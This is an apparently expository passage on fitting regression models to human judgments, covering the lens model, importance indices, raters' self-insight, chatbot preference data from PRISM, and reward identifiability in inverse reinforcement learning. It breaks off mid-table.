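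Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, works through an example with two raters, Judge 15 and Judge 18. Each of them read profiles of 100 people, made up of the same nine pieces of information, and rated every person's intelligence. Several days later they rated the same profiles again. Hoffman fitted one linear regression to each rater:

$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_9x_9 + \text{error}$$

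Each weight $b$ is the expected change in a judge's rating when one feature rises by a unit and the other eight stay the same. The fitted formula's predictions correlated at 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings and at 0.829 with Judge 18's. The correlations were about as high on a separate set of profiles.

No formula can perfectly predict a rater who rates the same cases differently the second time. Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.876 and Judge 18's at 0.836. The highest correlations a formula can be expected to reach are the square roots of those figures, 0.936 and 0.914. Compared with these limits, a weighted sum captured essentially everything repeatable about Judge 15's ratings. It missed 17.7% of the repeatable variance in Judge 18's, which might come from curved relationships or from features whose meaning to her depended on other features.

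### From inkblots to Air Force jobs

The method grew out of research on perception. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that people perceive the world by combining many fallible and overlapping signs, which he represented in a *lens model*. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Brunswik's student Hammond with first applying the model outside perception, in 1955. Hammond used a study in which 10 clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. He fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual judgments was 0.85. Because the patients had also taken an IQ test, Hammond could compare the signs that clinicians relied on with the signs that predicted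 IQ. Some clinicians relied on signs that did not predict IQ, and others neglected signs that did.

The name "policy capturing" came from the US Air Force. In the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*, Joe Ward recalls how he and his colleagues at Lackland Air Force Base arrived at the idea. In the 1950s they recognized that assigning people to jobs was mathematically the same as a transport problem they knew how to solve. The solution required a table of each person's value in each job, which nobody had. But the Air Force already employed counselors to place people, and their decisions were presumably useful. The researchers decided to fit regressions to those decisions and fill in the table with the predicted values.

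A reward model likewise gives a developer predicted judgments when the developer needs a measure of value. Tom Stewart, another judgment researcher, disliked the name "policy capturing", saying "we don't capture anything, we analyze judgment."

### Comparing a rater with the outcome

When the researcher knows the true outcome, such as each patient's IQ, she can fit two regressions on the same features, one predicting the rater's judgments and the other predicting the outcome. The *lens model equation* breaks the rater's accuracy down into parts:

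$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments in 259 task environments. Each environment is a set of cases with a known outcome. The version published in 2008 covers 249 environments, so its averages may differ slightly from these.

| Term | What it measures | Mean |
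|---|---|---|
| $r_a$, achievement | Correlation between the judgments and the outcome | 0.55 |
| $G$, matching | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | 0.81 |
| $R_e$, predictability | Correlation between the outcome and its regression's predictions | 0.79 |
| $R_s$, consistency | Correlation between the judgments and their regression's predictions | 0.80 |
| $C$ | Correlation between the errors of the two regressions | 0.05 |

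At these averages, nearly all of the accuracy comes from the product of $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$, which is 0.51. The part that depends on $C$ adds only 0.02.

The name "consistency" is slightly misleading. A rater who applied a nonlinear rule with perfect regularity would have a low $R_s$, because a linear regression would fit her judgments badly. Distinguishing her from an erratic rater requires repeated ratings, such as Hoffman's.

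$G$ is harder to interpret when features are correlated, because it compares predictions rather than weights. Suppose two features correlate at 0.9, the outcome depends only on one of them, and a rater attends only to the other. She puts all her weight on the wrong feature, yet $G$ is still 0.9. Even so, Karelaia and Hogarth found that $G$ was lower in environments with highly correlated features, averaging 0.76, than in those with uncorrelated features, where it averaged 0.89. Part of the gap arises because environments with correlated features also tend to have more features. When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for this, the negative relationship remained, though in one of their two regressions it was not quite significant.

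A high value of $C$ can reveal an omitted feature. If a rater uses valid information that the researcher has not recorded, both regressions will make errors in the same direction. $C$ averaged 0.17 in environments with expert raters and 0.03 in those with novices, which would make sense if experts notice things that researchers leave out. (Curved relationships could also produce it.)

But $C$, $G$ and $R_e$ all require a known outcome. No test establishes which of two condolence letters is better, so a researcher studying those judgments has only the rater's weights and $R_s$. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Hammond noted that this one-sided design was the most widely used version of the lens model.

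### A good fit does not reveal the process

Hoffman warned that even a formula that predicts a rater's judgments perfectly may not describe how she thinks. Suppose $X+Y$ predicts her judgments, where $X$ and $Y$ are positive features. Then $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$ predicts them just as well, because the two expressions are equal. The judgments alone are not enough to tell whether she is adding two numbers, taking a square root, or doing no arithmetic at all.

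Hoffman borrowed the term *paramorph* from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. The formula describes either mineral correctly but incompletely. Hoffman called a regression a *paramorphic representation* of judgment in the same sense, because it reproduces the ratings but doesn't establish the process that produced them.

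One of his examples shows that a good fit is weak evidence of how a judge reaches a judgment. A psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores, and said that some scores mattered only in pairs and that extreme scores mattered most. A model built to that description correlated at 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the eight scores correlated at 0.91. He may have been wrong about his own method, or the model may not have captured his description well. A weighted sum can also imitate a more complicated rule so closely that nobody can tell them apart in a sample of this size.

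Judgment researchers did not always heed the warning. In 1964, Hammond and his colleagues concluded that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to multiple regression "both in function and in content", as quoted by Dhami and Mumpower. Three decades later, Hammond called his emphasis on regression a "sin of commission".

### Which feature matters most?

Even a researcher who wants only to describe the ratings must decide what it means for one feature to matter more than another. The usual measures of importance mostly give the same ranking when features are uncorrelated, but they can give different rankings when features are correlated, even if the rater's rule is simple and the data contain no noise.

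Suppose a manager rates 40 job applicants. She gives everyone 30 points, then adds 16 for relevant experience, 12 for a professional certificate and 18 for a second language. Experience and certificates usually go together, with a correlation of 0.8. Eighteen applicants have both, 18 have neither, two have only the experience and two have only the certificate. Half of each group speaks a second language, so language is uncorrelated with the other two features. A regression recovers the 16, 12 and 18 points exactly, but the common indices of importance rank the features in three different orders.

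| Index | Experience | Certificate | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight, in points | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| Simple correlation with the rating | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Standardized weight | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Unique variance | 9% | 5% | 31% |
| Hoffman's relative weight | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| Dominance analysis | 36% | 32% | 31% |

The *simple correlation* measures how well a feature alone predicts the rating. Language comes last because each of the other features tends to occur with a companion feature, so its correlation also reflects the companion's effect. For example, applicants with a certificate score 24.8 points more on average than those without, though the certificate itself adds only 12.

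*Standardized weights* are computed with the rating and each feature measured in standard deviations, which puts features with different units on one scale. Their size depends on how much each feature varies, as with the weights fitted to the French chatbot votes.

*Unique variance* is the loss in explained variance when the analyst drops a feature and refits the model. Experience scores low on this index because the refitted model can use the certificate in its place. So a feature could matter a great deal to the manager and still have almost no unique variance.

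Hoffman's *relative weight* multiplies a feature's standardized weight by its simple correlation and divides by the total share of variance explained, so the results add up to 100%. *Dominance analysis* divides up the explained variance by adding each feature to every possible model made from the other features and averaging the improvement, first among models of the same size and then across sizes. Experience explains 64% of the variance by itself but adds only 9 percentage points to a model that includes the certificate, for an average of 36%. Later researchers devised another index, also called relative weights, that replaces the features with uncorrelated stand-ins. In this example it gives the same shares as dominance analysis.

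These shares usefully summarize how the features account for the spread of ratings in this pool of applicants, but they don't predict how earning a certificate would change an applicant's rating. The raw weight predicts that her rating would rise by 12 points.

Hoffman preferred his index partly because an ordinary regression can give a large weight to a feature that the rater never saw. In his illustration, one feature has a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings, a second has a correlation of zero with them, and the two features have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the features standardized weights of 0.80 and −0.57. Hoffman's index gives them relative weights of 1 and 0, which is right if the rater never saw the second feature.

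But a rater who did use the second feature could produce the same numbers. A manager might rate salespeople by their sales and mark down those who have large territories. Territory size might have no overall correlation with her ratings, because people with large territories also sell more. Its relative weight would then be zero, even though a larger territory would lower anyone's rating if their sales stayed the same. An analyst can't choose between the two readings from the correlations alone and has to know what the rater saw.

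The disagreement extends beyond regression. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, observes that nearly all schools of judgment research define weight as relative importance but measure it differently. Some researchers ask people to rate each feature's importance. Others look for trade-offs that leave people indifferent, such as how much extra they would pay for a car with better mileage. Shanteau adds that a weight has no meaning apart from the scale of the feature it multiplies, because a feature's influence can show up in either the weight or the scale. If the manager awarded points for each year of experience, an analyst who recorded experience in months would get a weight one-twelfth as large. The decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa, whom Shanteau quotes, denied that the constants in their model indicate relative importance.

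### Fourteen raters and three patterns of correlation

Raw weights also have the advantage of staying the same when a manager applies the same rule to a different mix of applicants. If the manager applied the rule to 40 applicants whose experience and certificates were unrelated, the raw weights would still be 16, 12 and 18, but the certificate's simple correlation would fall from 0.77 to 0.45, and the standardized weight on experience would rise from 0.50 to 0.59.

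This assumes that the manager keeps to her rule, but a real person might not. Once she noticed that experienced applicants nearly always had certificates, she might stop looking at the certificates. Lane, Murphy and Marques (1982), in *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, tested whether people's weights change in this way. Many researchers had thought policy capturing useful only with uncorrelated features, which they could arrange by making up the cases. Lane and his colleagues captured the policies of 14 people under three different patterns of correlation. The raw weights did not change significantly between patterns, but the simple correlations, the standardized weights and the semipartial correlations (whose squares are the unique variances) did. They concluded that the raw weight is the most appropriate index of importance.

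Arithmetic alone would shift the other indices, even for a rater who never changed her rule. The stability of the raw weights is more informative because it suggests that these people kept using the features in much the same way when the overlap changed. This supports treating a raw weight as a property of the rater rather than of the set of cases, at least in tasks where the researcher controls all the information.

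With only 14 people, though, the evidence is weak. A standard test comparing two of the patterns would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift only if the shift were at least about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual shifts. Such a test could easily miss smaller shifts, or individual shifts in opposite directions that cancel out.

The result also does not extend to data with missing features, because the raw weight on a recorded feature then depends on its correlation with the missing ones. Even a stable weight does not show that a rater values a feature. For example, the rater who judged tax answers by their length could have a stable weight on length without valuing it.

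### Good predictions from the wrong weights

Waller's point about fungible weights applies to the manager's ratings too. Giving one point for each of the three features produces scores that correlate at 0.99 with her ratings. Giving three points for the certificate, two for experience and one for the language reverses her order of priorities, but the scores still correlate at 0.92 with her ratings.

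Judgment researchers found a further reason to trust fitted weights in *bootstrapping*, their term for replacing a rater with the formula fitted to her own judgments. In *Man vs Model of Man*, Goldberg compared clinical psychologists with formulas fitted to their diagnoses and found that the formulas were generally more accurate, even on new cases. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports that this held for 26 of the 29 psychologists. The usual explanation was that a formula captures the rater's policy and removes her day-to-day inconsistency. The meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth is consistent with this explanation. The product $G R_e$, which estimates how accurate raters would be if they applied their weights with perfect consistency, averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the raters themselves.

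A formula can predict outcomes better than a rater does without using the rater's own weights. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reviewed cases in which formulas whose weights had the right signs but were otherwise random predicted outcomes better than both the raters and the formulas fitted to the raters. Dawes and Corrigan reached the same conclusion in a 1974 review, and found that equal weights did better still. So the success of bootstrapping is poor evidence that a regression has recovered anyone's particular priorities. A formula can do well if it has suitable features with the right signs and applies them consistently.

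Dawes used test scores, grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. Regression weights estimated on part of the data gave a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of the other students, while equal weights gave 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, though he could make that comparison for only 23 of the students. Estimated weights vary so much from sample to sample that, by Dawes's account, they need 15 or 20 observations per feature to beat equal weights on new cases.

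Whether a rater predicts better than her formula can also depend on how the analyst scales the features. In a study of 43 loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, the officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average and their formulas 43.3. Dawes knew of no other published exception to bootstrapping. When Goldberg reanalyzed the data after correcting the skewed distributions of several financial ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they came from.

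Models with equal or random weights are still weighted sums, but other models fit equally well without weighing features against one another. One such model, a *heuristic*, checks a few features in a fixed order and stops at the first that points to a particular decision. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Dhami tested a simple heuristic on bail decisions in two courts, and in both it predicted the decisions better than a more complex model based on the principles of due process. The benches appeared to follow what the police, the prosecution or a previous bench had decided, which Dhami describes as "passing the buck".

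Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, so they were probably not just proxies for the facts that the due-process model used. The motive is harder to infer, because a bench that wanted to avoid blame could make the same decisions as one that believed the police knew more than it did.

When features are correlated, a simple rule can reproduce most of the decisions of a judge who weighs several features. If the manager shortlists every applicant with at least 50 points, the rule "shortlist anyone with experience" matches 38 of her 40 decisions. Yet she considers all three features and gives the most points for a language, which the rule ignores. If experience, certificates and languages were unrelated, the same rule would match only 30. A researcher who saw only the correlated applicants could easily conclude that the manager considers only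 experience.

### Counting the features a rater uses

Many researchers have concluded that raters use only a few of the available features. For example, Viswesvaran and Barrick (1992) found in *Decision-Making Effects on Compensation Surveys* that most compensation specialists in a simulated wage survey relied extensively on two features. Researchers often count the features a rater uses by testing each weight for statistical significance and treating a feature as unused if its weight fails the test. Beckstead (2007) objects in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* that a weight can fail simply because the rater has judged too few cases.

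He gives an example with six features and 30 cases. One feature has an estimated weight of 0.267 with a standard error of 0.146, which is not significant at the 5% level. If the true weight were 0.267, the test would detect it only 42% of the time. The 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with a rater who ignores the feature and with one who gives it twice the estimated weight. Six more cases showing the same pattern would have made the weight significant, and the feature would have counted as used.

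The number of features a rater appears to use also depends on the significance threshold. In a study of 26 psychiatrists who decided whether to prescribe an antipsychotic drug on the basis of eight symptoms, the average number of symptoms counted as used was 2.4 at the 5% level, 1.9 at the 1% level and 1.0 at the 0.1% level. The count also depends on how predictable the rater is. With 160 cases and 19 features, Beckstead calculates that the smallest detectable contribution from the last feature is 0.8% of the variance if the other 18 explain 90% of it, and 3.9% if they explain 50%. Two people could therefore give a feature the same weight, but only the more predictable one would appear to use it. People usually report using more features than these tests find, and low statistical power could account for some of the gap.

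It can also make correlations among features seem to have an effect they don't have. In a 1978 experiment, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. When the researchers described the pigs on 11 uncorrelated features, the experts appeared to use 10.1 of them on average. When the experts judged photographs, in which the features were correlated, they appeared to use only 0.9. The researchers attributed the difference to the correlations. But each expert had judged 128 described pigs and only 16 photographs. When Beckstead calculated the effect sizes, many features were more strongly related to the judgments of photographs than to the judgments of descriptions.

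The same problem affects comparisons between regression and heuristics. In one study of 100 decisions by medical practitioners, regression models used an average of 3.13 features and the heuristic used 1.22, but the researchers counted features differently for each. They counted significant weights in the regressions, and for the heuristic they counted the features that gave the most correct predictions. The heuristic's lower count therefore doesn't establish that it is the simpler account. As Beckstead points out, a stricter significance level would presumably have reduced the count for regression and might have removed the difference.

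## Do raters' own accounts of their reasons agree with the fitted weights?

Fitted weights show only indirectly what raters care about, so researchers have often asked the raters as well. In a typical study, a rater judges a set of cases and then assigns points to each feature to show how much it counted. In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared these stated weights with regression weights, mostly for clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. All of the studies found serious discrepancies. Raters tended to spread importance over many features, while the regressions put most of the weight on a few.

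Nisbett and Wilson (1977) discuss this review in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and argue more generally that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On their account, a person asked for her reasons works out which causes seem plausible, using theories she mostly shares with others in her culture. This feels to her like introspection, and her answer is right whenever the theory happens to fit.

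In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. A model fitted to these choices with position as a feature would give position a large weight, which would correctly describe the choices but not anything the shoppers wanted from stockings.

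Another experiment tested whether people are better at explaining some judgments than others. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected each rating. For ratings of intelligence, the reported effects correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects. For ratings of how likable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Other people, who had read only a summary of each fact, predicted how it would affect their own ratings. These predictions correlated with the participants' reports at between 0.77 and 0.99, which suggests that both groups were applying the same theories about how such facts affect judgments.

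This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation compares only five averages, one per fact, so the 95% interval around 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. The averages also can't show whether individuals understood their own judgments. If half the participants favoured clumsy applicants, half marked them down, and each reported their own preference accurately, the average effect and the average report could both be zero. Critics later objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis found evidence that participants had some access to their reasons.

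Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that almost all the studies in the 1971 review found at least some agreement between stated and fitted weights. They attributed this agreement to training. Clinicians, for example, learn which test scores indicate schizophrenia, so they can recite the rule without observing their own thinking. To test for self-knowledge, Nisbett and Wilson proposed checking whether a rater's account of her own weights predicts her fitted weights better than her account of a typical colleague's weights does. This comparison matters for a theory of introspection, but an analyst who only wants to know the weights can use any accurate report, whether or not it comes from introspection.

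### Other ways of asking

A rater may know how she judges without being able to express it in points. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, therefore showed judges the policies fitted to several people's judgments, and the judges could often pick out their own. This is good evidence that they had some self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that they knew all their weights, because a judge can succeed by knowing one unusual thing about herself, such as that she ignores salary.

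The regression may also be wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to recover the same policy, one by the analyst and one by the rater, and that either can fail. In one of his examples, a formula used seven features to estimate applicants' chances of getting a university place. When his team analysed the formula's estimates as if they were a person's judgments, they found only five features to be reliably used, probably because of the low statistical power that Beckstead described. A rater who followed the formula exactly and reported using all seven would have seemed to exaggerate.

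Rakow was commenting on *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), a critical review by Newell and Shanks that sets standards for tests of awareness. One standard is that the questions must be about whatever drove the behaviour. Asking a rater for points fails this standard if she takes a shortcut like the heuristic in Dhami's bail study, because she has no set of points to report.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each with nine listed attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used to choose. The researchers fitted models of several shortcuts as well as the usual weighted sum. The weighted sum described only 40% of participants.

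Stated and fitted weights agreed far better than in the older research. The average correlation within a participant was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations for the rest were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% reported them correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

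Morris and colleagues also ran a control like the one Nisbett and Wilson had wanted. They showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to work out the weights. These observers' answers correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so participants knew something about their own choices that an attentive outsider could not infer.

The conditions favoured self-knowledge, however. The researchers told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, and the fitted models used the same attributes that participants saw. By contrast, a rater comparing chatbot answers has to judge their qualities from the text, and the analyst has to guess which properties of the text the rater noticed. The lower figure for films may reflect correlated features, since real films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too.

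### What chatbot users say they want

Chen compared people's stated priorities with their scores for chatbot answers in the PRISM dataset. PRISM's survey, which 1,500 people completed, asked how important it was, from 0 to 100, that a chatbot be factual, helpful, safe and creative, write well, reflect the person's values, and present several viewpoints. Many people rated nearly everything as important, with averages of 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, so Chen measured each priority relative to the person's own average. Of those surveyed, 1,396 went on to talk with chatbots. In each conversation, up to four chatbots answered the participant's opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen analysed the scores for 29,347 answers.

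Chen designed a feature that a computer could measure for each of the seven qualities. The feature for factuality was the density of numbers and capitalized words, the one for safety was a count of cautionary phrases, and the one for helpfulness was the answer's similarity in meaning to the request. Five other features, including length and the use of lists, covered properties that the survey had not mentioned. Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjustment for the other features, the chatbot and the answer's position on the screen. The difference was 3.7 points for similarity to the request and almost zero for cautionary phrases.

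Stated priorities barely predicted which of the designed features a participant rewarded. When a participant rated a quality one standard deviation higher relative to their other priorities, the weight on the matching feature rose by an average of only 0.09 points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). Helpfulness was a partial exception, because people who gave it a higher absolute rating did put more weight on similarity to the request.

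The result changed when Chen measured the qualities by how people perceived them. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite answer on all seven qualities. For each participant, Chen averaged the other participants' ratings of each chatbot to score how factual or creative people found it. Chen also tried an intermediate measure, which combined all twelve text features in the proportions that best predicted people's perceptions.

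| How Chen measured each quality | Effect of a stated priority on its weight, in points | Effect with all three measures in one model |
|---|---|---|
| The designed text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| A combination of all twelve text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the chatbot | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who said that factuality mattered to them tended to favour chatbots that others found factual. But the chatbots' scores on the seven qualities had an average correlation of 0.92, so the effect might have reflected a general liking for good chatbots. Chen checked this by pairing each priority with the scores for a different quality, and the average effect fell to −0.06. After Chen removed what the seven scores had in common, an effect of 0.29 remained, so some of the agreement was specific to the quality people named. But because the scores describe chatbots, they can't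 show that a participant found any particular answer factual.

The designed features probably failed because most were poor measures of what people perceived. The density of numbers and capitalized words was barely associated with perceived factuality (0.01 on a standardized scale), while length was modestly associated with it (0.09). Someone who asks for facts may therefore reward longer answers because those answers look more informative.

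Chen found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about this weight. Chen identified the requests with word-matching rules that missed an estimated four in five, so the strength of the link between requests and weights is uncertain.

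Participants also rated how much each quality had influenced a particular choice. These ratings were strongly associated with how well they thought the chosen answer did on that quality (standardized coefficient 0.55), but hardly at all with the matching text feature (0.03). People may know which perceptions guided them, or liking an answer may have influenced both sets of ratings, which they gave together after the conversation was over. Nisbett and Wilson found such an effect of liking when they showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings.

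The self-reports did little to improve predictions. A model that ignored individual differences correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers in new conversations. Letting stated priorities modify the feature weights lowered this by 0.23 percentage points, and adding past requests about length and formatting raised it by 0.13. A more flexible model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

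### What a mismatch can mean

A mismatch between raters' stated reasons and their fitted weights is evidence of poor self-knowledge only if the weights are accurate, and for individual raters they often aren't. Participants in PRISM had a median of six conversations. Chen estimated that they really did differ in how much they rewarded length, but weights fitted to two random halves of a person's conversations were almost unrelated. In simulations with differences of the estimated size, the two halves correlated at 0.044 for length. By the standard formula for combining halves, a weight fitted to all of a person's conversations would correlate at only about 0.29 with their true weight, so even people who could state their weights perfectly would appear to know little about themselves. Chen's main tests avoid this problem by pooling participants to check whether those with a given priority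 reward the matching feature more on average.

Correlated features can create a mismatch between stated and fitted weights even with many more judgments. Suppose a rater truthfully says that informativeness counts three times as much as length. She rates 100 answers in which the two features correlate at 0.9, and her rule explains half the variance in her ratings. The regression has a 13% chance of giving length the larger weight. If the features were uncorrelated, the chance would be less than one in 100,000. The analyst can check her account by using both sets of weights to predict new ratings. If the stated weights predict about as well as the fitted weights, the new ratings give little reason to doubt her account.

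The rater and the analyst may also mean different things by "important". A manager might truthfully say that a conviction for fraud matters more than anything else in an applicant. If only one applicant in 200 has such a conviction, it will explain little of the variation in her ratings. The raw weight on a conviction could still be the largest, if the analyst has enough such cases to estimate it. Similarly, chatbot users may care a lot about safety but have little chance to show it when nearly every answer is safe.

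Raters may also use the same word for different qualities. One may call an answer factual because it contains many facts, and another because it contains no errors. To distinguish this ambiguity from bad measurement, an analyst could have independent judges score the answers for factuality without seeing the ratings. If raters' stated priorities predict their fitted weights on the judges' scores but not on the density of numbers, then number density was a poor measure of factuality. If stated priorities predict the fitted weights only when each rater scores factuality herself, the raters probably mean different things by the word. Each rater should score factuality before comparing the answers, so that her preference for one answer has less effect on the scores.

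A more direct test of self-knowledge would use pairs of answers that differ in a single property. Chen proposes an experiment like this, which would vary the properties independently and ask people beforehand about their abstract and concrete preferences. A rater might predict that a paragraph of filler wouldn't affect her choices, then choose the padded answer 70% of the time. She would have been wrong about what influences her choices, but not necessarily about what she wants. The rater who picked tax answers by their length could sincerely report that she cares about accuracy, and that report would be a better guide to her values than the weight on length.

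## Which reward functions fit the same choices equally well?

People often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who walks from her office to a café every evening may like the café, or it may just be on her way home, and ten years of such walks would fit both explanations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what someone wants from behaviour like this, where each action affects later choices. Ng and Russell introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Later researchers worked out which explanations remain possible even with unlimited data of a given type. Their results also cover chatbot comparisons, which are single-step decision problems.

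### A commute with three places

Suppose the commuter is in one of three *states*: at the office, in the café or at home. At the office and in the café, she can either stay for ten minutes or walk on to the next place. The commute ends when she gets home. A *reward function* $R$ gives each step a number, and she wants the largest total, with each reward multiplied by 0.9 for every step of delay. This 0.9 is her *discount factor*, $\gamma$.

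She gets a reward of 10 for getting home and 0 for every other step. From the café, walking home is worth 10 if she goes now and 9 if she waits a step first. From the office, walking home without waiting is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and waiting a step first lowers that to 8.1. Her best rule of behaviour, or *optimal policy*, is therefore to always keep walking.

An analyst who sees her always walk on has to reason backwards. Write $a$ for the reward of staying at the office, $b$ for walking to the café, $c$ for staying in the café and $d$ for walking home. Walking on is optimal whenever

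$$c \le 0.1\,d \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \le 0.1\,(b+0.9\,d)$$

She loses a tenth of $d$ by waiting in the café, so the wait must not be worth more than that, and the second inequality applies the same reasoning to the office. Many sets of four numbers satisfy both inequalities. Four zeros do, because every policy then earns the same total and any behaviour is optimal. Observing optimal behaviour can therefore never rule out that a person is indifferent to everything.

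Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general version of these inequalities. For rewards that depend only on the state, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, and $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the total discounted reward from each state. The inequality means that a single departure from the policy never increases this total. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the reward functions that satisfy the inequality, the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Like a ridge penalty, this rule selects one solution when many fit the data.

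### Moving the reward from home to the café

Some of these alternative rewards follow a simple recipe. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, called its *potential*, with zero for the end of the process. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, define

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential shaping*. If the café has a potential of 10 and the other two places have a potential of 0, the commuter's rewards become:

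| Step | Original reward $R$ | Shaped reward $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the office | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the café | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in the café | 0 | −1 |
| Walk home | 10 | 0 |

The shaped reward describes someone who loves arriving at the café, mildly dislikes sitting in it and gets nothing from going home, but she behaves the same way. Walking straight through from the office is worth 9 under both rewards, and pausing once in the café is worth 8.1 under both ($0.81 \times 10$ under the original reward and $9 - 0.9$ under the shaped one). Each place's potential is added to the total when she arrives and subtracted when she leaves. Only the potential of her starting point remains, and it shifts every route from there by the same amount. A café potential of 5 would give her 4.5 for reaching the café and 5 for reaching home.

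Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number is guaranteed to be safe without more knowledge of the environment. They were writing for engineers who give learning systems intermediate rewards as hints, and they traced some well-known bugs to hints that did not have this form. Engineers can safely add rewards that do have it, but an analyst trying to recover the original rewards cannot tell from optimal choices alone whether such rewards were added.

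### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns the true reward $R^*$ into data. For one source, $f(R^*)$ might be an optimal policy, and for another it might be the win rate in every possible comparison. With unlimited data the analyst learns $f(R^*)$ exactly, so the rewards that remain possible are

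$$\{R : f(R) = f(R^*)\}$$

This is the *ambiguity set*. It usually contains many functions, so the reward is only partially identified.

Real people do not always take the best action. Suppose the commuter walks on with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is how much more walking on is worth to her than waiting and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The gap is 1 in the café and 0.9 at the office, so she walks on 73% and 71% of the time. An analyst who knows how noisy her choices are can work back from these rates to the gaps, which turns the two inequalities into equations:

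$$0.1\,d - c = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1\,(b+0.9\,d) - a = 0.9$$

Her lapses rule out the all-zero reward, but two equations still leave two of the four numbers free. These correspond to the potentials of the office and the café. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the general count for a closely related model of noisy behaviour. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find and the choice rates give $n(k-1)$ independent equations, so $n$ numbers stay free. An analyst can assume any totals for what the person expects from each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those totals and her behaviour.

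Comparisons can reveal more than the commuter's noisy walking does, depending on what raters compare. If she compares complete commutes that start at the office, the analyst learns nothing more, because each such commute has the same total under $R$ as under $R'$. Comparing fragments of a commute is more informative. Under $R$, the walk to the café and a ten-minute wait there are each worth 0, so she should choose each half the time. Under $R'$, they are worth 9 and −1, so she should almost always choose the walk. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of fragments of every kind determine the reward of every step that can occur.

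| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
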